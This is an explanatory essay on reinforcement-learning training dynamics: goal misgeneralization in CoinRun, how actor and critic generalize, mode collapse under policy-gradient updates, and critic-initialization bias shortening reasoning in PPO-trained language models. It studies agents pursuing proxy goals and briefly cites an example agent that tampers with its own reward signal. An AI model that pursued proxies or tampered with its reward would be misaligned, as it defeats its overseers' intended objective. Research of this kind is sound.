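In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

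Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, using γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. They then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and more random placement helped further. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on its actions.

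The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, the agent kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, putting them in separate places in about 1% of levels was enough to keep the agent from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

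They also prove that training can settle on a proxy if the levels that distinguish it from the real goal are rare. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1% of the highest possible return, so a training method that gets within 1% of the best policy might settle on that agent. The proof doesn't depend on a critic, so an agent trained without one could learn the same proxy.

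### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, a term they take from Shah and colleagues. It occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal, and so gets low reward. An agent that got stuck or ran into a saw would instead have failed to generalize its capabilities.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as the output of a device d, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions:

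p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

The researchers checked the definition on a small grid where they had moved the goal. The calculated probability that an agent had produced a path was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

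*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. For CoinRun, they watched what the agent did and proposed a proxy that would explain it.

An agent can learn a proxy that matches the reward imperfectly. In another game from the same paper, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless.

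The definition concerns only the agent's behavior, so the critic has to be examined separately.

### Testing the critic and the actor separately

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its average prediction was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

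The researchers also calculated how much the critic's prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of images, since they found it hard to interpret whether a given pixel raised or lowered the value, and they allow that the coin may have had some effect.

In ordinary levels, an agent that runs right behaves the same as one that runs to the wall, so the researchers needed a different test for the actor. They made a version in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going right every time, which showed that the actor had learned to move right. The critic, however, had learned to predict reward from the wall. In a typical run, its prediction was highest around step 35, just before the wall, where the coin would usually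 have been in training.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an actor that generalized consistently with the critic would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. This is a stricter standard than PPO training imposes, because PPO doesn't train the actor to look for the states with the highest predictions, and the actor chooses its actions without the critic. The agent could not go through the wall in training, so no update taught it to stop there. The test shows that the actor and the critic generalized differently, but not that the actor failed to learn from the critic's signal.

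In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) suggest why the actor and critic might pick up different features. They describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. Acting well only requires knowing whether the current part is defective, but predicting the return also requires knowing how many parts are left. They also trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network held 35% more information about which level the agent was in, while the actor's held 20% less.

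The same reasoning may apply to the wall. An actor in CoinRun mainly needs information about what is in its way, while a critic needs information about how close the end is. This explanation is still a guess, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their network, and Garcin and colleagues didn't test for proxies.

### Looking inside a CoinRun critic

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined the value function of another CoinRun agent in more detail. This agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on an earlier version of the game, in which the coin was always at the end, and failed only about one level in 200. Since the coin was the only reward, the critic's output was roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

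The researchers worked out how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the critic's predicted value and grouped the contributions into a few features. Some features responded to recognizable objects. Coins usually raised the predicted value, and saws and enemies usually lowered it.

The network also detected an object that wasn't there in two cases. In one, it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, it mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a saw, and the prediction fell from 94% to 85%, also for one step. Neither error affected the agent's behavior.

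Errors this brief would also do little harm in training. With λ = 0.95, most of the false 3-point rise would cancel when the prediction dropped back on the next step, so the action that led to the false coin would get about 0.15 points of undeserved credit.

To check that they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove its saw feature. Collisions with saws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible to the original network, the figure was 32.20%, so the edited network still had other ways to detect saws. The researchers had found the feature by studying the critic's output, but removing it also changed the actor's behavior. The actor and critic used the same hidden layers, so they could share features even if the critic's advantages had no effect on what the actor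 learned.

What a critic learns also depends on the variety of its training levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly as each level went on. They suspect the network had memorized how many steps were left. The agent finished almost every training level but fewer than two-thirds of new ones.

Hilton and colleagues' critic assigned value to coins, while Langosco and colleagues' critic showed no discernible response to them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the networks and the versions of the game differed. A coin might also raise the predicted value at the end of a level but not in the middle of one.

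### Whether the critic misled the actor

The experiments don't establish that the critic learned to value the wall and then trained the actor to run there. An example from Hilton and colleagues helps show why. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. Several different critics can produce that rise. The last row is an addition to their example, to match what Langosco and colleagues found.

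| How the critic divides the rise | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 points for the coin, −1 for the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 points for the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |

In training, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so all three critics would make the same predictions and produce the same TD errors, and the policy updates would be identical at any λ. The critic's reliance on the wall therefore need not have caused any wrong updates. A critic that relied only on the coin would have reinforced running right just as strongly, and so would the plain return.

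The critic may still have had some influence. Its inaccurate predictions early in training could have favored one habit over another. But if the actor had simply copied the critic's proxy, it would probably have treated the wall as special, and it ran straight through. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize this way even if the critic had learned the true value function.

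Garcin and colleagues tested whether information passes from a critic to an actor when the two have separate networks. They gave the critic an extra training objective that arranged its internal features according to differences in value. The actor's features often changed in the same direction, though less. The advantage estimate was the only link between the networks, so the critic could have affected the actor's features in two ways. Its signal might have led the policy to visit states that contained more information about value, or it might have trained the actor to extract more of the information available.

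Garcin and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of the available value information the actor's features captured. That fraction didn't change significantly, which favors the explanation that the critic changed what the actor saw. This is evidence against a direct transfer of knowledge in PPO, but the measurement covers only the total amount of information about value. An actor could switch from relying on the coin to relying on the wall without changing that total.

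### How further training could show transmission

A direct test would have to separate the coin from the wall while the agent is still learning. Researchers could train an agent on ordinary levels, with separate networks for the actor and the critic, and then continue training on levels where the coin is away from the wall. One copy of the agent would keep its original critic, and another would start with the same actor but a critic retrained on the altered levels until its predictions matched Monte Carlo values. Both copies would need the same λ in each comparison, since λ also affects the noise. If the agent with the original critic ran to the wall more often at low λ, and the difference shrank as λ approached 1, the critic's error would have reached the policy through the reinforcement signal.

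The distance to the coin would matter too. Suppose the original critic predicts 10 at the wall and 0.1% less for every step away from it. These are roughly the true values in training for an agent that always reaches the coin. In an altered level, the agent is 100 steps to the left of the wall, with the coin behind it. It either turns back to the coin or runs to the wall and stays there, and the critic doesn't change. The table gives the signal for the first step in each direction.

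| λ | Running to the wall | Turning back, coin 10 steps away | Turning back, coin 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | −0.001 | +0.51 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −9.05 | +0.86 | +0.47 |

At λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the average update pushes the agent toward the wall even if the coin is only ten steps behind it. At λ = 0.95, the setting Langosco and colleagues used, the agent learns to turn back only for coins within about 30 steps. At λ = 1, it learns to turn back for more distant coins too. If the coin lay directly in the agent's path, its reward would enter the first TD error and hide the critic's mistake at every λ. The test levels therefore need coins at several distances from the agent's usual path.

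The critic would also learn during the test, and λ affects how quickly. PPO usually trains the critic on targets calculated with the same λ. If the agent stands at the wall, where the critic predicts 10, the target is 9.99 at λ = 0 and about 9.80 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 it is 0 if the run continues until the episode ends. A low λ would therefore let more of the critic's error reach the actor and make that error last longer. Running the test once with a frozen critic and once with a learning one would separate the two effects.

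The effects of what an actor learned earlier could be mistaken for the critic's influence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach an object of one color and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them to reach a second object. They tested 108 agents by letting them choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the new feature. A CoinRun agent might therefore keep running to the wall after the coin moves because of what its actor had already learned, so both copies in the test must start with the same actor.

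A difference between the two copies at λ = 1 would be harder to interpret. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train on many levels with one critic. If the critic can't tell an easy level from a hard one, it predicts a value in between. Poor actions in the easy level can then return more than predicted and get reinforced, while good actions in the hard level return less than predicted. The average update is still correct, but individual updates can put the policy on a much worse path.

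When Liu and colleagues gave the critic the identity of the current level and a separate output for each level, the average score on unseen levels across the Procgen games rose by 40.8%. The actor received no extra information. The critic can therefore affect how well a policy performs in new levels even when its errors cancel on average. A gap that remained at λ = 1 in the CoinRun test could come from this effect, so the evidence for transmission would be how much the gap grew as λ fell.

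## A baseline that keeps reinforcing the same action

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) gives a small example in which a critic whose estimates never converge can keep reinforcing the same action without limit. The post presents this as a possible cause of mode collapse, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on one output even though others are almost as good. Other researchers replied that the critic wasn't the cause. The arithmetic supports their objection, because a perfect critic would change the policy in the same direction at the same average rate.

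### A wedding or a party

A language model has written "We had a" and must choose the next word. "Wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5, and then the episode ends. As with the delivery robot's doors, the policy has a softmax preference for each word, starting at zero. After each episode, the reward minus the critic's prediction V(s) is added to the preference for the chosen word. The critic's prediction starts at 0 and its learning rate is 1, so each update sets the prediction to the latest reward.

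The first four rows below follow the post, and the last two continue the pattern.

| Episode | Word | Critic's prediction | Reward minus prediction | Preference for "wedding" | Preference for "party" | Probability of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
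| 5 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.92 |
| 6 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.95 |

When the policy repeats its previous choice, the preferences don't change. But each switch to "party" lowers the preference for "party" by 0.5, and each switch back raises the preference for "wedding" by 0.5, so each pair of switches widens the gap between the two preferences by 1. The gap has no upper limit, although it grows more slowly as "party" becomes rarer. At a gap of 7, the policy chooses "party" about once in 1,100 episodes.

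Turner wanted a single kind of reward event to provide a finite amount of reinforcement. He also objected that the update penalizes "party" even though it earns a positive reward. If "We had a party at Chuck E. Cheese" earned a reward of 2, a model that had learned to avoid "party" might never generate the full sentence and receive that reward.

### Subtracting the value of the chosen action

Turner and Einhorn propose replacing V(s) in the TD error with the critic's prediction for the action taken:

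δ* = r + γV_φ(s′) − Q_φ(s,a)

This is called the action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. In the example, the first "wedding" produces an update of +1 and the first "party" an update of +0.5. After that, the critic predicts both rewards correctly, so every update is zero. The preferences stay at 1 and 0.5, and the model writes "wedding" 62% of the time.

The same thing happens with slower learning. Suppose the critic moves Q_φ(s,a) a fraction α of the way toward the reward at each visit, while the policy adds η times the same error to its preference. The preference then always changes by η/α times as much as Q_φ(s,a) does. If Q_φ(s,a) starts at 0 and the two rates are equal, the total change in the preference is exactly the reward R(a), and the policy ends at

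π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a))

where π₀ is the starting policy. For a choice between pizza, worth 10, and cookies, worth 11, an even start leads to 27% pizza and 73% cookies. The ordinary update would move toward choosing cookies every time.

Under this rule, if the critic is right about the next state, the average of δ* for an action is its true value minus Q_φ(s,a), which is the critic error with its sign reversed. The policy therefore learns only from the critic's errors, and it would learn nothing from a critic that was accurate from the start. Early errors also affect the policy permanently. If the critic started at 0 for "wedding" and −1 for "party", the preference for "party" would rise by 1.5 and the preference for "wedding" by 1, so the model would end up writing "party" 62% of the time.

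Even with a finite limit on reinforcement, a policy can end up choosing the same action almost every time. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or tamper with its own reward signal for 100. It starts out tampering 99% of the time. They report that it ends up eating pizza 0.02% of the time, but their rule adds the rewards to the starting preferences, which gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹.

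### A prisoner's dilemma against itself

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a three-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network used in language models, that could output only "cooperate" or "defect". It played a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move was its own previous move. After cooperating, it received a reward of 2 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating again. After defecting, it received −0.74 for defecting again and −1.76 for cooperating. With γ = 0.5, alternating was the best strategy. From a cooperative start, it returned 1.49, compared with 1 for always cooperating.

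PPO settled on alternating almost at once, and its runs looked nearly identical. ACTDE did not settle on one strategy, but its results varied from run to run. Over ten runs, the average probability of alternating rose above 90% and then slowly declined to about 70% after 10,000 epochs.

It is unclear where that decline would have ended. Alternating would settle at about 42% if the policy converged to a softmax over the strategies' returns, and at 33% if it converged to uniform play over the three strategies in the test. Turner and Einhorn leaned toward expecting uniform play, partly because of a trial with different payoffs, and said this would be disappointing. A rule that drifts to uniform play would eventually erase what the policy had learned from the reward. The results also changed with details such as whether the program normalized the advantages. Einhorn had hoped to compare the two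 rules on pretrained language models playing a text adventure, but the models never learned to play it.

### Whether the oscillation causes the collapse

Sourbut, in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, attributes the oscillation to the critic's learning rate. If the rate stays constant, the estimated advantage can oscillate even though the true advantage doesn't. He attributes policy collapse to poor exploration rather than to oscillating value estimates.

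We can check the claim about oscillation by giving the model an exact critic. If the policy picks "wedding" with probability p, the true value is 0.5 + 0.5p. Choosing "wedding" then widens the gap between the preferences by 0.5(1 − p), and choosing "party" widens it by 0.5p. On average, the gap widens by p(1 − p) per episode.

With the jumping critic, the gap widens by 0.5 whenever the word differs from the previous one. If the policy barely changes between episodes, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the gap again widens by an average of p(1 − p) per episode. The last reward is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the policy's average reward.

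The post's update is simplified, since a full policy-gradient step changes the preferences for both words. With the same step size, the full step also widens the gap by p(1 − p) on average. Any baseline that depends only on the state cancels out of this average. At this rate, from an even start, the probability of "party" falls to about 0.1% after a thousand episodes. A better critic would make the updates less noisy but would not change the policy they lead to.

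Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate, and concluded that the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example. This conclusion doesn't follow, because ACTDE also changes what the policy is trained to do. The post notes that the plain policy gradient, which has no critic, also allows unlimited reinforcement.

The ordinary update favors "wedding" because always writing "wedding" maximizes expected return. Sourbut argues that this is often what we want, since we should nearly always take the best action once we know which it is. For example, he would not want to keep choosing at random between ice cream and a slap in the face. Another commenter on the post describes a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. A softmax over those rewards would choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions.

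Turner argued that reward shapes the computations a network learns to run, rather than defining what is best. In his view, training an AI to reason correctly doesn't require reinforcing a line of reasoning forever. This is a reason to want a different training target, but it doesn't show that the critic caused the collapse, or favor the softmax over other targets. The softmax's probabilities also depend on the scale of the rewards. If pizza were worth 100 and cookies 110, the share of cookies would rise from 73% to 99.995%.

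When Turner wrote most of the post, he thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, caused mode collapse in language models. By the time he published the post, he thought this training contributed less than he had first believed.

### The term that ACTDE leaves out

Subtracting Q_φ(s,a) changes the target of training because the baseline now depends on the action. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correction that such a baseline needs. For any baseline b(s,a), the update keeps its original average if it has the form

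(Â − b(s,a)) ∇ log π(a|s) + ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) b(s,a)

Here Â is the estimated advantage or return. The second term is the gradient of the baseline's average under the policy, with b held fixed. If b depends only on the state, this term is zero. ACTDE has an action-dependent baseline but omits this correction term.

In the wedding example, an accurate Q_φ(s,a) makes the first term zero, so the entire policy gradient comes from the correction. Adding the correction back would widen the gap by p(1 − p) per episode and again push the policy toward "wedding". ACTDE avoids the collapse because it omits the correction, which is the part of the update that increases expected return.

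Earlier researchers had used action-dependent baselines for another purpose, to reduce noise without changing the target. Tucker and colleagues split the noise in the policy gradient into three parts, from the states visited, the action chosen in each state and what happens afterward. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the choice of action. On simulated robots, learned action-dependent baselines reduced noise no more than state-only baselines did. One team had reported reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but Tucker and colleagues traced these to a poorly trained value function and got a comparable reduction with a state-only baseline.

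Some of the earlier methods had still learned faster because of an error in the code. One of them, Q-Prop, rescaled the first term but not the correction, so the two no longer matched. When Tucker and colleagues fixed this, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on two simulated robots. The version with the error did better than both. A biased update can therefore be useful, but its results are then weak evidence about noise reduction. A commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post pointed out that Q-Prop's correction is essentially DDPG's training objective.

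### Collapse without a learned critic

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected-return objective itself. They analyze a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient, with no sampling noise and no learned critic. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and true advantages a, they prove that

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

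For "wedding" and "party", the right-hand side is p(1 − p), the rate found above. This rate shrinks as "party" becomes rare, so the ratio of the two probabilities grows roughly in proportion to training time. The abstract instead describes exponential divergence.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards. This holds for equally good outcomes when a worse one is also possible, but if every outcome earns the same, all advantages are zero and their equation gives no change. Suppose A and B each earn 1 and C earns 0, and the policy starts at 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. According to the equation, by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has about 88% and B only 11%. Moving probability from B to A doesn't change expected return, so this collapse comes from following the gradient with a softmax policy rather than from the objective.

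They found a similar effect in a grid where 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 led to another with the same reward. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of samples. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would reach the first outcome 83% of the time, but the trained policy reached it nearly every time, even when training included a bonus for randomness. Since GRPO has no learned critic, an unstable critic can't explain this result.

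The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀. The penalty is normally a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a strength τ. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best policy under this penalty as π₀(a) exp(V(a)/τ), rescaled to sum to one, where V(a) is the expected reward of action a. With τ = 1, this is the policy ACTDE reaches in the simple case, and it doesn't depend on the critic's starting values.

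A penalty can still leave little variety. With τ = 0.05, "party" would end up at about 0.005%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that weak penalties and equal rewards, both common in practice, tend to define a target that is itself collapsed. Under the formula, two correct answers that earn the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model, even if that was 99 to 1.

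Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. In their analysis, the policy ends up with probabilities proportional to the rewards. The table compares this rule with the others when all start from equal preferences.

| Training rule | "Wedding", rewards 1 and 0.5 | "Wedding", rewards 10 and 5 | Cookies, rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 100% | 100% | 100% |
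| ACTDE, or KL penalty with τ = 1 | 62% | 99.3% | 73% |
| Reward divided by probability | 67% | 67% | 52% |

They tested the change on a language model with 4 billion parameters, using puzzles that each have several valid answers. On puzzles about cause and effect, repeated sampling recovered 44% of the valid answers, compared with 16% for ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90% and 32% for reconstructing 3D shapes, and 61% and 10% for logical expressions.

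*MaD-RL* (2026) helps explain what this change optimizes. It shows that training with a reward equal to an outcome's target probability divided by its current probability, minus 1, minimizes the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a policy for missing outcomes that the target includes. Sinha and colleagues' scaled reward has the same form, apart from constants, with the target proportional to reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the reverse KL divergence in the standard objective and suggests that training directly toward a target with forward KL could avoid the collapse.

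Using forward KL only as a penalty gives less protection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the policy still collapses if the difference in reward is large relative to the penalty's strength. For example, if the best strategy starts with a probability of 50% and earns 0.5 more reward than any other, a penalty of strength 0.01 leaves the others with a total probability of at most 1%.

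Dividing by probability works with GRPO because the program can count how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't carry over directly to PPO with a learned critic, because PPO's updates then depend on value estimates instead of outcome counts. They leave that extension as an open problem.

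## How a badly initialised critic damaged long reasoning in a language model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe a language model whose answers became much shorter and whose scores on competition mathematics fell soon after PPO training began. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The collapse went away when they retrained the critic and left the reward unchanged. Turner and Einhorn, by contrast, blamed the critic for a collapse that would have happened even with a perfect critic.

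### One round of PPO on a language model

In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a checker or a reward model scores each finished answer. Each token is an action, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) gives it an advantage based on the critic's predictions and the final score. PPO usually stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved about 20% in the intended direction. The critic trains on the same answers.

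With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the TD error for every token but the last is the change in the critic's prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.34 when the model writes "therefore", the TD error for that token is +0.04. The reward appears only in the last token's TD error.

### Why a reward model makes a poor critic

A reward model and a critic both read text and output a number, but a reward model scores a finished answer, while a critic has to predict from unfinished text what score the current policy will eventually get. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and this training uses only its output at the end-of-text marker. The reward model normally stays fixed after that, but the correct predictions for the critic change as the policy improves.

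Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) report in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that all the reward models they examined gave almost always negative outputs before the end of a text. For one short summary, the output was −4.87 after the first token and −7.04 after the fifth. It rose from −4.63 to 0.24 over the closing words "leave me alone?" and reached 0.65 at the end marker, the only output that counted as a score.

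Researchers nevertheless often started the critic as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues did so because it can improve the first policy updates. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a widely available training library, lists it among its tricks for stable training. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compared this method with starting the critic as a copy of the language model. The critic copied from the reward model had larger errors for about the first 20 iterations, but after that it had smaller errors and led to higher rewards.

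The practice was less risky with short answers. Huang and colleagues' summaries had at most 53 tokens, so with λ = 0.95 the last TD error still had a weight of about 7% in the first token's advantage estimate, even in the longest summaries. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and over that length the same weight falls almost to zero.

### Value initialization bias

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a few dozen examples of reasoning. They then trained it with PPO on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and other hard problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. They initialised the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95.

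The checker scored only the final answer, so the reward was unlikely to favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked at the advantages. The critic's predicted values tended to rise over the course of a response. Each rise produced a positive TD error, and these errors added up to larger advantages for earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues call this *value initialization bias* and conclude that it made the model favor early tokens and write less.

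The policy chooses between tokens at the same point in an answer, not between an early token and a late one, so large advantages early in an answer don't by themselves explain why answers get shorter. The bias formula for critic errors explains the shortening. Ending the answer leads to a state with no critic error, since nothing remains to predict, while continuing leads to unfinished text, which the critic undervalues.

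Suppose a model is partway through its reasoning. It has a 20% chance of being right if it answers now and a 60% chance if it reasons for another 200 tokens first. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the true values of these choices are −0.6 and +0.2. The model makes each choice half the time. A critic copied from a reward model predicts −2 at this point, and its prediction rises by 0.005 with each token of reasoning. For simplicity, the final answer takes one token. The table gives the average signal for each choice.

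| Critic | λ | Answer now | Reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a reward model | 0.95 | +1.40 | +0.10 |
| Copied from a reward model | 1 | +1.40 | +2.20 |
| Accurate | 0.95 or 1 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

With the copied critic and λ = 0.95, the update favors answering now, although reasoning first is better by 0.8. At λ = 1, the signals for both choices are too high by 1.8, but the difference between them is correct. An accurate critic gives the correct difference at either value of λ.

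The policy can therefore learn to stop early even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that a plain PPO model ended up answering questions without reasoning.

### How the final reward fades

A low λ also reduces the effect of the final reward on early tokens. With γ = 1, the last TD error has a weight of λⁿ in the advantage estimate for a token n places earlier.

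| Distance from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999888 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 36% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | effectively 0 | 0.004% | 89% |
| 8,192 tokens | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 40% |

At λ = 0.95, nearly all of the signal for a token 100 places from the end comes from differences between critic predictions. The signal is roughly the critic's average prediction over the next twenty or so tokens, minus its prediction before the token. The last column comes from *Le Critique* (2026), which chose λ so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would keep about 40% of the final signal. The paper warns that testing only a few widely spaced values of λ can easily miss the useful range just below 1.

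If the critic is accurate, this decay does no harm, because the predictions already contain what the reward would have added. But when the critic's training targets use the same λ, the critic learns its prediction 100 tokens from the end almost entirely from its own later predictions. Information about the final score then spreads backward only over many updates, as the penalty for a fall did in the 1983 pole balancer. Yuan and colleagues argue that this keeps the critic inaccurate during training, even if it started out well.

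### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues made two repairs and named the result value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The first, *value pretraining*, freezes the policy and trains the critic, using λ = 1, to predict the final scores of the answers that policy writes. Policy training starts only after the critic has learned to do this.

The other repair, *decoupled GAE*, uses separate values of λ for the critic and the actor. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the actual final score. The actor keeps λ = 0.95 to limit noise. The paper suggests that noise does less harm when fitting the critic's predictions than when updating the policy.

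They also claim that using any value function in the actor's update adds no bias, but their derivation shows this only for the prediction subtracted as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the update also uses the critic's later predictions, and errors in those can still bias it. Decoupling helps by making those predictions more accurate.

Critic pretraining had been used before. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommended it, and InternLM2's developers trained their critic for 50 iterations before unfreezing the actor. More recently, *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, pretrains a critic for one full pass through a set of training tasks before the main run with detailed rewards.

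### What the repairs changed

After value pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved per attempt, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Training method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

Part of the paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, comes from using a higher limit of 16,000 tokens in the runs behind the second figure. With the same limit for both figures, the improvement is from 5.6 to 41.9.

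The length of critic pretraining also mattered. At the same stage of training, models scored 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of scores and then which tokens made success more likely. They attribute the lower score at 150 steps to overfitting, though one score per setting is weak evidence that 100 steps is exactly the best length.

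They also varied the actor's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. The AIME score was 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Relying partly on a pretrained critic therefore seemed to help, probably because it reduced noise.

The evidence for each repair is incomplete. Yuan and colleagues say that they removed each repair in turn, but their table has no row for VC-PPO without value pretraining. The row without decoupled GAE is also hard to interpret, because it matches the row for an actor λ of 1 on three of four measures, including both AIME measures, and differs only on a coding test. If both rows come from a run where the actor and critic used λ = 1, the gain from 29.4 to 41.9 would show the benefit of a less noisy actor update, but not that bootstrapped targets had damaged the critic.

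### What VAPO added

VAPO supplied the missing test of value pretraining. It kept both repairs and added five changes, one of which adjusts the actor's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. Each token's signal then depends mainly on the next 5% of the answer's length, instead of the next twenty tokens.

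Even so, the last TD error reaches the first token of a long answer with a weight of only about e^(−1/α), or two parts in a billion. The learning signal for early tokens therefore still comes almost entirely from the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) later tested values of α up to 1.5, where that weight is about 51%.

The other four changes don't concern the critic. VAPO allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, gives every token equal weight in the loss, adds direct imitation of correct answers, and samples several answers per prompt. Yue and colleagues removed each change separately and measured the score on AIME 2024.

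| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| Without looser clipping | 46 |
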